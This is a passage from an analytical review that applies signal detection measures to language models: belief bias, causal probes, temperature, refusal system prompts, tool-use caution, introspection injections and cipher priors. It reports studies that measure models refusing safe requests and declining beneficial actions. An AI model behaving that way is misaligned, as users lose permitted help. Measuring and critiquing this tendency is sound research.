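The last column, calculated from the published totals, shows a problem with the items. Half of the syllogisms use made-up words such as "blargs", and Poddar and colleagues count the conclusions of all these syllogisms as unbelievable. As a result, the agreeing set has 18 valid arguments and 64 invalid ones, while the conflicting set has 58 valid and 20 invalid. A model that tends to answer "incorrect" will therefore score higher on the agreeing set, even if believability has no effect on its answers.

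Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of the valid arguments and 2% of the invalid ones. Accepting arguments at these rates regardless of believability would produce a gap of 43 points. Gemma 3 27B leaned towards accepting arguments, which alone would produce a gap of −25 points. Its actual gap was closer to zero, so believability probably affected it in the usual direction, even though the negative gap suggests the opposite. Across all 14 models, general leans towards accepting or rejecting arguments would produce about 7 points of the 10.8-point gap.

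### What a threshold can do by itself

Balancing the items would solve that problem, but the gap would still not show where the bias lies. Suppose a model has a *d'* of 2 for every kind of argument, and that believable conclusions put its criterion at −0.5 and unbelievable ones at +0.5. Its accuracy is then Φ(1.5), or 93%, when logic and belief agree, and Φ(0.5), or 69%, when they conflict. The gap is 24 points, yet the model distinguishes valid from invalid arguments equally well throughout. Another model can have the same two accuracies for a different reason:

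| | Only the criterion moves | Discrimination also changes |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts valid, believable | 93% | 90% |
| Accepts invalid, believable | 31% | 52% |
| Accepts valid, unbelievable | 69% | 90% |
| Accepts invalid, unbelievable | 7% | 4% |
| Accuracy, agree / conflict | 93% / 69% | 93% / 69% |
| *d'*, believable / unbelievable | 2.0 / 2.0 | 1.2 / 3.0 |

Readers can tell these models apart only if a study publishes all four acceptance rates, and preferably the number of arguments behind each. Poddar and colleagues don't publish all four rates. They argue that yes/no answers avoid the problem of curved ROCs, but a yes/no answer still depends on a threshold.

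Easy questions can also hide a bias, as Section 1 noted. With a *d'* of 5, the same shift in criterion produces a gap of only 2 points, so believability may still bias Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers despite its small gap.

### Discrimination changes too

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) does report the four rates, for ten open models. Its summary measure is again the gap between agreeing and conflicting items, which can be the same for models that make different errors. Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 4B both have a gap of 21.3 points, but Qwen3 14B rejected 39% of valid arguments with implausible conclusions and accepted only 9% of invalid arguments with plausible ones, while Gemma 3 4B made the two errors at similar rates (28% and 32%).

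The rates give a usable *d'* and *c* for six of the models when they answered without written reasoning:

| Model | *d'*, plausible | *d'*, implausible | *c*, plausible | *c*, implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.26 | 1.51 | −0.37 | +0.39 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.06 | 2.18 | −0.69 | +0.56 |
| Qwen3 14B | 3.26 | 2.17 | −0.30 | +0.81 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.82 | 2.68 | −0.34 | +0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.52 | 1.87 | −0.15 | +1.40 |
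| Gemma 3 27B | 3.12 | 2.23 | −0.66 | +0.45 |

(The other four accepted every valid argument with a plausible conclusion, which makes *z* infinite.)

In all six, the criterion is lower for plausible conclusions, as expected from a response bias. But *d'* is also higher for these conclusions, though the difference is negligible for Qwen3 32B. People whose discrimination changed showed the reverse pattern, doing better on conclusions they disbelieved. The individual values are rough because each rate comes from 75 to 120 arguments.

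A shift in criterion could still explain all of the results if the spread in strength among invalid arguments were 1.4 to 3 times the spread among valid ones. The models' logit margins would show whether the spreads differ this much, but Bertolazzi and colleagues report only the models' answers.

Part of the difference may come from how the models interpret the task. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise. A model that takes "valid" to mean "sound" (valid, with true premises) will therefore reject such an argument even if it follows the logic correctly. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that models learn this confusion from their training text, because most of the valid arguments in it are also sound.

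Written reasoning helped most of the ten models. Their gaps ranged from 6 to 42 points without it and from −1 to 15 points with it. The benefit was less reliable in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026), which scored six open models by multiplying accuracy by one minus the gap. Written reasoning raised the average score from 58 to 72, but Mistral 7B's score rose only from 30 to 34.

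### Are plausibility and validity mixed inside the model?

Bertolazzi and colleagues argue that the content effect arises because the model represents validity and plausibility in similar ways. They computed a "validity direction" by taking the model's internal states just before the answer and subtracting the average state for arguments the model called invalid from the average for those it called valid. They computed a "plausibility direction" the same way, using a task in which the model judged whether single statements were true.

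In the later layers of two models studied closely, the validity and plausibility directions had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Directions for two control concepts were much less similar to the validity direction. Adding or subtracting the plausibility direction flipped the models' verdicts on validity, and doing the same with the validity direction flipped their verdicts on truth. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect tended to be larger when the validity and plausibility directions were more similar.

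If this account is right, belief changes the evidence itself, much as in the argument-strength account of human belief bias. But the results also fit an effect at the answer stage. "Valid" and "true" are both affirmative answers, so the two directions may overlap because both include a general tendency to say yes. The control concepts (harmless or harmful, broader or narrower category) don't test this well, because their answers don't divide as clearly into yes and no.

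Sorting the states by the model's own verdicts would also mix some plausibility into the validity direction, even if the model represented the two separately. At the published rates for Qwen2.5 32B, 67% of the arguments it called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 38% of those it called invalid. A more biased model would show more of this mixing, so the sorting itself produces part of the correlation with the content effect.

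Written reasoning removed most of the content effect without significantly changing the similarity between the directions, which suggests that overlap alone is not enough to produce the bias.

Steering experiments leave a similar ambiguity. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) added a fixed vector to the activations of several small models. For Llama 3.2 3B, no steering strength improved the overall results. Steering in one direction helped on valid arguments and steering in the other helped on invalid ones, as would happen if steering shifted the model's criterion for calling an argument valid.

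They then chose the direction of the push separately for each argument. The method found the labelled training examples whose states were most similar to the new argument's. If most of these examples were valid arguments, it pushed towards "valid", and otherwise towards "invalid". Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 92.6%.

The states therefore contained information about validity that the model had not used in its answers. However, the search for similar examples is a trained classifier. Its training and test arguments came from the same set of logical forms, so the classifier may have recognised the forms without detecting any judgement of validity that the model had computed.

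Maraia and colleagues trained small networks to convert a language model's internal states for an ordinary syllogism into its states for the same argument written with letters, such as "All X need Y". Feeding the converted states back into the language models raised their average score from 58 to 97. But the training pulled each state towards abstract arguments of the same validity and away from those of the opposite validity, so the small networks may have learned to judge validity themselves.

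### Causal Tongue-Tie

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) report a much larger difference between what a probe finds and what a model answers. They used yes/no questions about cause and effect from CLadder. In 80 of the questions, the evidence in the prompt contradicts common sense, for example by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. Nine post-trained models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, answered between 35% and 53% of these questions correctly.

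Ding and Zhang trained a linear probe on questions where the evidence agrees with common sense, then applied it unchanged to those where it does not. The probe's accuracy on the second set was between 0.97 and 1.00 for every model. A base version of Qwen2.5 7B showed the same gap between the probe's accuracy (0.99) and that of the model's answers (0.49), so assistant training did not create the gap. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the answer the evidence supports but answer according to common sense.

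The probe may have had an easier task than the model. Its training data paired each question with its reversal ("Does A cause B?" and "Does B cause A?"), and Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe's label is partly confounded with the question's format. They also appear to have tested the probe and the model's answers on different sets. The probe's accuracy of 0.994 corresponds to 159 correct out of 160 and is impossible with 80 questions, whereas the accuracies of the model's answers are possible with 80.

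They also built stricter items that separated direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. On these, the probe and the models' own answers were both right every time for Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral 7B, so the gap between them disappeared.

Other controls partly support the probe. Probes trained on random labels scored 0.64 to 0.69, well below the real probe but above chance because some kinds of cause and effect appeared in both training and test data. A probe trained on one wording averaged only 0.67 on four others. On another set of causal questions, the CLadder probe scored 0.84 and 0.91 at a layer chosen after seeing the results, but 0.51 and 0.61 at the layer used elsewhere in the paper.

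Ding and Zhang also tried to correct 42 wrong answers from Qwen2.5 7B by replacing the model's final state with the one from a commonsense question it had answered correctly. This corrected 24 answers, compared with 13 when they used a random question's state. But they made the replacement after the last layer, at the position that produces the answer, so the model gives the other question's answer. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about what the model had computed for the original question.

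Ding and Zhang read every answer from the sign of the logit margin but do not report an AUC for the margin. Their published totals allow a partial check. Qwen2.5 7B answered "yes" to 27 of the 38 questions where that was correct (0.71) and to 29 of the 42 where it was not (0.69), which gives a *d'* of 0.06. The two rates would differ much more if a constant bias had merely been added to good evidence, so a misplaced threshold is a poor explanation for this model's answers. Qwen2.5 1.5B and DeepSeek 7B answered "yes" to all 80 questions, so their totals give no usable *d'*.

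When Ding and Zhang reworded the question and fitted a new threshold to Qwen2.5 7B's margins, a single cut-off near −6 separated the two answers perfectly in the calibration set. They dismissed this as a threshold artefact. But a response bias would produce this pattern of good separation around a badly placed threshold, so the margins may deserve a closer look.

The same model was almost always right when it chose between two causal arrows labelled A and B. Ding and Zhang take this as evidence that the ordinary yes/no format causes the failure. But according to their appendix, the correct arrow was always A. The model did not favour A in every format, but because the correct label never changed, this test cannot show whether the model could tell the correct arrow from the incorrect one.

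### Correct answers that come from belief

Another experiment on CLadder suggests that the models may have had less causal evidence to express. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) replaced everyday names such as "smoking" with symbols and kept the numbers and causal structure the same. If familiar names mainly distracted the models from answers they had worked out, the symbols should have helped.

Instead, on questions about the effects of interventions, the average accuracy of five small models fell from 61.8% to 54.2%, close to chance. Nine larger models, including Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2, lost 6.7 points on average. Losses were largest on topics with strong real-world associations, such as vaccines (21 points), and almost absent on questions that had used made-up names from the start. The models had apparently relied on real-world beliefs for some of their correct answers. Yu and Zhou did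 not single out questions that contradict common sense, so models may still compute correct answers to those questions without outputting them.

A model can also favour its own earlier answer when world knowledge plays no part. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.1, conversations about invented words, adding one fact at a time and asking whether a conclusion still held. Nearly all the models handled facts that supported their previous answer better than facts that defeated it. This could again be a lean towards "yes", because after a "yes", the correct answer stays "yes" if the new fact is supporting and changes if it is defeating. But several models also correctly stated that a new fact weakened the conclusion and then kept the conclusion anyway, so the relevant information was visible in their output without a probe.

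## Can a model's response bias be measured and moved apart from its ability to discriminate?

Any pair of hit and false-alarm rates yields a *d'* and a *c*, because the formulas only transform those rates. Calculating both numbers therefore doesn't show that they measure separate properties of the observer. Psychologists justify the separation with experiments. When they pay people more for hits, or tell them that signals will be common, people say "yes" more often, so *c* falls while *d'* stays about the same. When they make the stimulus fainter, *d'* falls. Applying the theory to a language model requires similar evidence, above all a change that shifts *c* without affecting *d'*.

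### Temperature

Temperature looks like a natural way to move a model's response bias without changing its ability to discriminate. Sampling divides every logit by the temperature before computing probabilities, so a high temperature flattens the probabilities and makes unlikely words appear more often. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, predicted in advance that temperature would act like a payoff. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in total. The evidence on each trial was the average log-probability of the words in the model's answer. Correct answers counted as signal and wrong ones as noise, so AUC measures how well a model's own probabilities separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

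The criterion moved as predicted, but AUC also rose by 0.07 to 0.15 between the lowest and highest temperatures for every model and question set. The prediction allowed for a rise of 0.016. Accuracy fell at the same time. For the base version of Llama 3 8B on trivia questions, AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.86 while accuracy fell from 59% to 34%.

As temperature rose, the model got more questions wrong, but its probabilities became a better guide to which answers were wrong. In a payoff experiment, the stimulus stays the same when the person moves the threshold. Here the stimulus is the model's own answer, so changing the temperature can change the stimulus. Cacioli attributes the rise in AUC to the spread of the log-probabilities, which grows with temperature and separates right answers from wrong ones more clearly. The new mistakes may also be easier to detect, because a wrong answer at a high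 temperature is often a low-probability sample, whereas at a low temperature it is usually the model's most probable answer.

The shift in the criterion, *c*, is weaker evidence than it sounds because the models never accepted or rejected an answer. The analysis applied fixed cut-offs on the probability scale, so *c* could shift simply because the scores did.

With one-word answers, dividing both logits by the temperature also divides the margin between them, which changes neither the sign of any margin nor their order. The most likely answer and the AUC of the margins therefore stay the same, but the probabilities of sampling each answer change. At a temperature of 1, the biased model from Section 1, with margins of 4 for true statements and 2 for false ones, says "yes" to 98% of the true statements and 88% of the false ones, which gives a *d'* of 0.92 and a *c* of −1.64. Raising the temperature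 to 2 leaves the model's evidence unchanged, but the rates fall to 88% and 73%, which gives a *d'* of 0.56 and a *c* of −0.90.

Cacioli compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B at a temperature of 1. Their *d*ₐ was nearly equal (1.45 and 1.39) while their criteria differed by 0.48, which suggests that post-training changed the response policy more than the ability to discriminate. But the claim of equal ability is doubtful, because their AUCs were 0.84 and 0.77, with confidence intervals that don't overlap, and AUC, unlike *d*ₐ, does not assume normal distributions.

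### Instructions to refuse

A more direct approach is to tell the model to be cautious. When Cacioli tried this on factual questions, *c* moved by at most 0.11 and *d*ₐ fell by 0.11 to 0.25, the opposite of the intended pattern. Instructions about refusing dangerous requests worked better. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models with 72 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a user's request. The prompts varied in what they prioritised, such as answering or refusing, and in how clearly they stated it. Each model received the same safe and unsafe requests under every prompt. Refusing an unsafe request counted as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm, so a lower *c* means the model refuses more readily.

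| Clarity of the system prompt | *d'* | *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Vague ("Be safety-first") | 2.36 | 0.51 |
| Explicit conditions | 2.35 | 0.44 |
| Explicit, with a rule for uncertain cases | 2.41 | 0.36 |

Clearer prompts made the models more inclined to refuse, and the small differences in *d'* were not significant. Whether the prompt prioritised answering or refusing had a larger effect. Average *c* fell from 0.55 with prompts that put answering first to 0.30 with prompts that put refusing first, and *c* fell in all 13 models. For a model with a *d'* of 2.4, this change would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%.

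The separation wasn't perfect, because the priorities also affected *d'*. Its average ranged from 2.25 to 2.46 across the priorities, a significant difference, but the priority explained only 8% of the otherwise unexplained variation in *d'*, compared with 29% in *c*. Part of the effect on *d'* may come from the scoring. About a third of all responses asked for clarification, which counted as not refusing, so a model that recognised a dangerous request and asked what it was for would be scored as a miss. Prompts that encouraged such questions had one of the lowest values of *d'*, at 2.28. The three frontier models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) answered only 28 to 30 requests each, too few to rank them, but the main result also holds for the ten open models alone, which received 850.

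### A scale with a fixed zero

Each test has its own neutral point for *c*, so a *c* of +0.4 on one benchmark can't be compared with +0.4 on another. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, tried to fix this with FLIPACT, a test in which a rule calculates the evidence. Each question describes an object in some state and asks whether using a certain tool would be a wise choice. The state is a whole number *v*, with 0 for normal, and the tool changes it by *m*:

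evidence = |*v*| − |*v* + *m*|

The evidence is positive when the tool brings the object closer to normal, and only then is "yes" correct. A humidifier adds 2 steps of moisture. In a very dry room (*v* = −2) the evidence is 2 − 0 = +2, and in a dangerously wet one (*v* = +3) it is 3 − 5 = −2. Both questions require the same knowledge about humidifiers, so a model that always approves of them gets one wrong. Dong and colleagues then fit a curve to each model's answers:

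probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(evidence − τ)))

The slope *a* measures sensitivity. The criterion τ is the level of evidence at which the model says "yes" half the time. A positive τ means the model is more reluctant to act than the rule.

Of the 44 open models, 21 answered without written reasoning and had a criterion that could be estimated reliably from the data, and 18 of these were conservative. The January and June 2025 releases of Mistral Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10 but similar accuracy, at 61% and 64%. The published totals imply that the January release approved 44% of the helpful actions and 22% of the others, while the June release approved 76% and 48%.

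The graded scale is less useful than intended because the models responded to the direction of the evidence but not its size. The median model answered "yes" to 13–17% of actions with negative evidence and to 40–52% of all other actions, including those that left the object no better off. For 9 of the 21 models, the "yes" rate never reached 50%, so their τ is extrapolated from the fitted curve.

In practice, τ is almost exactly −0.09 + 3.22 × *c*/*d'*, with *c* and *d'* computed from the ordinary hit and false-alarm rates. A model with a *c* of 0.5 would have a τ of 0.72 if its *d'* were 2, but 1.52 if its *d'* were 1. The weaker discriminator appears more conservative even though *c* is the same. The sign of τ is therefore much more reliable than its size, and larger models tend to have a τ nearer zero partly because they discriminate better.

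A model's criterion on FLIPACT is also a poor predictor of its criterion on other tests. Across 18 models, sensitivity on FLIPACT correlated at about 0.7 with sensitivity on three of four other tests of when to act. The correlations for the criterion were −0.02, −0.01, 0.19 and 0.51, and the 0.51 depended on three models. Models don't seem to have a general level of caution that holds across tests. Similarly, Bhatt and Ivanova's corrections for answer bias rarely worked on another dataset.

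### A threshold or a liking for "no"?

A model that often says "no" to "Is using the tool a wise choice?" may want strong evidence before it acts, or it may just favour the word "no". Dong and colleagues separated the two by reversing the question. Asked "Is using the tool a mistake?", a model that favours action should say "no". If *t* is the threshold on the evidence and *b* the preference for "no", then

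τ for the original wording = *t* + *b*

τ for the reversed wording = *t* − *b*

The term *t* is half the sum of the two criteria, and *b* is half their difference. Qwen3 14B had criteria of +2.62 and, on average, +1.46, so *t* was 2.04 and *b* was 0.58. Most of its caution therefore concerned the action.

In four of the 16 models tested this way, three from the Qwen3.5 series and GLM-4 32B, *b* was between 3 and 4 while *t* was within one unit of zero. These models mostly said "no" however the question was phrased, so their apparent caution was a bias toward the word. The other twelve were still conservative after the correction. Among them, three Gemma models, Phi-4 and the January release of Mistral Small said "yes" when it meant not acting, agreeing on 75–90% of the questions that the tool would be a mistake or unwise.

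Even *t* may include more than a threshold. If a model interprets "wise" as requiring the best available tool, the evidence it weighs is lower than the rule's. The same ambiguity between a shift in the threshold and a shift in the evidence arose with human belief bias.

People who answer surveys tend to agree with statements whatever their content, an effect of roughly 10%. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o, for the same tendency, using nine tasks on legal texts. A neutral question offered two options, such as "Valid" or "Void", and other versions turned the first option into a yes/no question. In English, "no" was 31% to 203% more common than the second option in the neutral version. In four of the five models, "no" also seemed to become more common when the question was "Do you disagree that…?", where "no" means agreement. Braun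 concluded that the models lean towards "no" regardless of what it implies. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

The published counts do not support this conclusion well. A consistent model that says "yes" to 40% of the "Do you agree…?" questions should say "yes" to 60% of the "Do you disagree…?" ones, so the two shares should add up to 100%. A bias towards "no" would lower the total. In English, the total was 98% for GPT-4o and between 120% and 130% for the other four models, so those four favoured "yes" across the two wordings. The apparent rise in "no" under "disagree" comes from comparing it with how often the models chose the second option under neutral wording, although "no" to a "disagree" question corresponds to the first option.

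All the yes/no versions produced fewer judgements in favour of the first option than the neutral question did. The neutral question always listed that option first, so some of the difference may come from a preference for whichever option is listed first. FLIPACT's reversed wordings are better evidence of a bias towards "no", which appeared in a minority of models.

### Moving the criterion from inside

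Dong and colleagues also tried to move the criterion by steering. They trained a probe to predict a model's own "yes" or "no", whether or not it was correct, and added the probe's direction to the internal states. All five models in the main test then became more likely to call a tool on another benchmark, When2Call. The January release of Mistral Small called a tool in 55% of cases instead of 37%, its *c* went from +0.39 to −0.13, and its accuracy fell by 3 percentage points. This is limited evidence that sensitivity was unchanged, because the researchers chose only among steering strengths that kept *d'* within 25% of its original value. In a wider set of sixteen models, eleven moved significantly towards acting, but only four passed both controls that tested whether the effect depended on the probe's particular direction.

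A second, more convincing experiment trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves, which removed the need for steering. On new FLIPACT questions, the criterion of Qwen3 8B went from +2.33 to −2.11, while its slope changed little, from 0.47 to 0.55. On six outside benchmarks, *c* moved towards acting in all 23 model-benchmark pairs that could be scored. On the five benchmarks where AUC could be calculated from the answer probabilities, its changes were equivalent to zero within 0.02. This is close to the selective effect that payoffs have on people.

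Much of the shift was a preference for the word "yes". On FLIPACT, most of it changed sign when the wording was reversed. But on two of the outside benchmarks, which had no yes/no answer, the shift was larger than in models trained to imitate a copy with an artificially raised score for "yes". So something beyond the word carried over, at least in the two models tested. If the goal was only to correct a threshold, adding a constant to the score of an answer word worked about as well as steering.

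Training on the correct answers, by contrast, raised accuracy on FLIPACT by 17 to 24 percentage points and made the slopes much steeper. It also brought τ close to zero, as the formula partly predicts when *d'* rises. Written reasoning significantly improved sensitivity only in models with 4 billion parameters or fewer. In Qwen3.5 27B, it lowered τ from 2.67 to 1.57 but left the slope about the same, so reasoning can increase hits by reducing caution.

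### When a model says it notices something

The same problem arises when researchers ask models about their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added a pattern representing a concept, such as "bread", to the internal states of Anthropic's Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one.

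The "yes" answers mean little without the false-alarm rate. Base models often reported injections that had not happened, and none had a detection rate above its false-alarm rate. When Opus 4.1 was asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised its rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 responses suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

A false-alarm rate from trials without an injection still isn't enough, because the injection might push the model towards "yes" whatever the question. Lindsey therefore injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally says "no", and the rate of "yes" did not rise. But this control can miss a general shift towards "yes". Suppose injection adds 2 to every margin. A factual question with a margin of −10 goes from a 0.005% chance of "yes" to 0.03%, which is too small a change to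 notice. A question with a margin of −3.5 goes from 3% to 18%. The question about injection could have had a margin of −3.5 without injection, because zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of controls on Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. They injected a concept into an earlier part of the conversation, removed it before asking the question, and measured the probability of "yes" directly.

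| Question | Chance of "yes" without injection | Largest shift with injection (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly "no" (Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?) | about 0% | under 0.2 |
| Clearly "yes" (Is water composed of hydrogen and oxygen?) | about 100% | under 0.2 |
| No settled answer (Does pineapple belong on pizza?) | about 50% | 8.0 |
| Common misconception (Do snakes have eyelids?) | unreliable | 25.8 |
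| Was a concept injected? | 0.8% | 39.1 |

(The last row is for a prompt that included a document explaining how a model might detect injections. Without the document, the chance of "yes" only went from 0.2% to 0.3%.)

The clear questions have the same weakness as before, since their probabilities are close to 0% or 100%. The pineapple type is more informative. A rise from 0.8% to 39.9% corresponds to about 4.4 on the margin, and the same push would take a question from 50% to 99%. The pineapple questions moved by 8 points at most, so a uniform push of that size can't be the explanation, provided that each question started near 50% and the 50% isn't an average of extremes. The misconception questions are more worrying because they moved more than the injection question did under several prompts, which suggests that injection also disturbs other answers the model is unsure of.

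A push towards "yes" could also be specific to questions about strange experiences. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, kept the wording of the injection experiment but asked Qwen3 235B whether another model had received an injection, whether it felt as though it had hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, the model answered "yes" about another model as often as about itself. Even at a layer where it did not, it claimed to feel hands on 29% of trials and agreed about the cow on 16%. It reported its own injections more often than that, so there is some evidence of detection even under the strictest comparison. But 75% of its wrong answers about which concept was injected were "apple", as if it had detected something odd without identifying it.

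Asking a model which concept was injected, rather than whether one was, avoids the problem of a bias towards "yes". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had their model choose from a shuffled list of nine concepts. Its internal states just before the output contained up to 1.66 bits of information about the right choice, out of a possible 3.17. Lederman and Mahowald object that this shows only that the injected content persists and influences the choice, not that the model recognises it as an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that limit.

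### What a correlation of 0.999 shows

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, measured the push towards "yes" in logits, where a floor effect cannot hide it. They injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B at 40 combinations of layer and strength, and recorded how far the margin for "yes" rose on a question about injections and on factual questions whose answer is "no". The two rises correlated at 0.999. In the main text they conclude that the model's reports were pure yes-bias, but in an appendix they contradict this by describing the same correlation as evidence of genuine sensitivity to the injection.

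The correlation alone supports neither. If stronger injections raise both margins, the two can correlate almost perfectly even when the margin on the injection question rises three times as much as the margin on the control. The main text has better evidence, because its points lie on the diagonal and the average difference between the two rises is −0.006, with an uncertainty of 0.033. If injection raises both margins equally, there is no extra rise on the injection question to attribute to detection.

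The appendix reports the same figure, −0.006, but as the average signal on the control question itself, using a different question and only 12 combinations of layer and strength. A flat signal on the control question would indicate detection only if the signal on the injection question had clearly risen, and the appendix reports no such rise. The identical figures from two different designs also suggest a reporting mistake.

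The main reading is therefore better supported, but it applies only to one model's yes/no answers. Some information about the injection did reach that model's output. When Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of five sentences and asked the model which one, it chose correctly about 88% of the time at the best layer and strength, against 20% by chance. In a version with ten sentences, its accuracy averaged 17% over all settings, against 10% by chance. A general push towards "yes" cannot help the model choose a sentence number, but the altered sentence may attract the model's attention without the model representing that the sentence was altered.

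Hahami and colleagues suggest that the bias may not arise in models as large as Claude, since Lindsey found no such effect there. But Lindsey's control counted Claude's answers, and a shift like the one that is obvious in Llama's logits could leave those answers unchanged.

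## Why do models replace a correct answer with a more common one?

So far the output prior has mostly favoured either "yes" or "no". When a model has to produce a word or a number, the prior covers everything it might write, and the model often writes a more common word or a rounder number instead of the right answer. Ciphers, counting and acronyms are useful for studying this because each question has exactly one right answer, and how common that answer is in ordinary text should make no difference.

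### Accuracy rises with the probability of the answer

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that the likelihood of the correct answer would affect a model's accuracy even on tasks where this should not matter, because models learn by predicting the next word of ordinary text. They asked GPT-4 to decode sentences in rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Some sentences came from a news site, others had unlikely words swapped in, and a third set had these words shuffled into nonsense. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the news sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. When it had to reverse the order of words in a list, its accuracy was 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was an unlikely one.

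The errors also supported this explanation. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in an ordinary sentence, so that the correct decoding was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl", and in another sentence it wrote "others" instead of "otters". On items like these, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one.

The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), covered five models. The probability of the answer affected accuracy in every combination of model and task except two, and in one of those the model scored 0% throughout. When the models counted the words in a list, accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten. GPT-4's accuracy correlated more strongly with how often a number occurs in text (0.84) than with its size (0.70). McCoy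 and colleagues claim only that rare answers are harder for models. That claim would still hold if a model got them right with a better prompt.

### Bayes' rule with imperfect evidence

They explain the effect with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The last term is the output prior. The term before it is the likelihood, which measures how well the input fits that output. In a cipher, only one output fits the input, so every other output has a likelihood of zero and the prior cannot matter. But a model estimates the likelihood imperfectly and gives some wrong outputs a small likelihood, so the prior affects which output the model produces.

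Suppose the model's reading of the encoded letters favours "owl" over "own" by 50 to 1, while "own" is 1,000 times as likely at the end of that sentence. The model will favour "own" by 20 to 1. If the letters favoured "owl" by 100,000 to 1, "owl" would win by 100 to 1. In logarithms, this is the sum of evidence and bias from Section 1, with a separate bias for each word. (Like Cheng and colleagues, McCoy and colleagues mean this only as a description of behaviour.)

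On this account, a common word can replace the right one because the prior is strong or because the evidence is weak. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages when the shift was 1, 3 or 13, the most common shifts on the internet, and under 3% at every other shift. At a shift of 10, it decoded a sentence about a university professor as "To be or not to be". The prior had hardly any evidence to override in that case, so an answer like this is not a sign of hidden knowledge. The "owl" error is a better candidate for hidden knowledge because the model had decoded the rest of the sentence.

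### When the letters are on the page

Written reasoning makes part of the evidence visible. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-4 decode seven-letter strings one letter at a time and then write the whole word. They compared common words such as "mariner" with nonsense such as "xcbrouw". Each row of this table covers 100 strings:

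| Shift and type of string | All letters right | …but final word wrong | Some letter wrong | …but final word right | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, common | 26 | 7 | 74 | 34 | 53% |
| 4, nonsense | 21 | 14 | 79 | 1 | 8% |
| 13, common | 16 | 1 | 84 | 55 | 70% |
| 13, nonsense | 16 | 9 | 84 | 19 | 26% |

GPT-4 got the individual letters right about equally often for common words and nonsense. Its final accuracy on the two differed by 45 points at a shift of 4 and 44 points at a shift of 13, so nearly all of that difference arose when it put the letters together.

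The prior did spoil some correct work. After decoding every letter of a nonsense string correctly, GPT-4 still gave the wrong string more than half the time. But these cases account for only 14 of the 92 wrong answers on nonsense at a shift of 4, and 9 of the 74 at a shift of 13. Most of the gap between common words and nonsense comes from common words that GPT-4 got right despite wrong letters. Comparing accuracy on common and rare answers therefore overstates how much knowledge the prior suppresses, because the prior also produces correct answers that the model had not worked out. (At a shift of 13, Prabhakar and colleagues suggest, the model may also have decoded some words directly from memory.)

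The letters helped only when GPT-4 wrote them down. When Prabhakar and colleagues told it to think of each letter but write an asterisk instead, its accuracy fell to about what it was without any steps, which was zero at most shifts.

Models trained to reason at length before answering still show the effect. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested an early version of o1, OpenAI's first model of this kind. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to write more hidden reasoning when the answer was improbable. McCoy and colleagues could not tell whether the prior enters while the model writes its reasoning or when it settles on an answer, because OpenAI did not show the reasoning.

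The amount of reasoning a model uses can show that a task is harder for it even when its accuracy does not. o1 formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but it needed far more reasoning for the second letters, which is the rarer task. Newer models may get all of these questions right, in which case the length of their reasoning could be the only remaining sign of the prior.

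### Locating the prior in Llama 3

Zhang and colleagues measured the output prior of Llama 3 8B, which had decoded the letters of "infidel" but then written its anagram "infield". They gave the model nearly the same cipher prompt, but told it to guess the answer before it had seen the encoded text. They then recorded its logits for the first tokens of thousands of seven-letter words. These logits rank the words by how strongly the model favours them without the encoded text.

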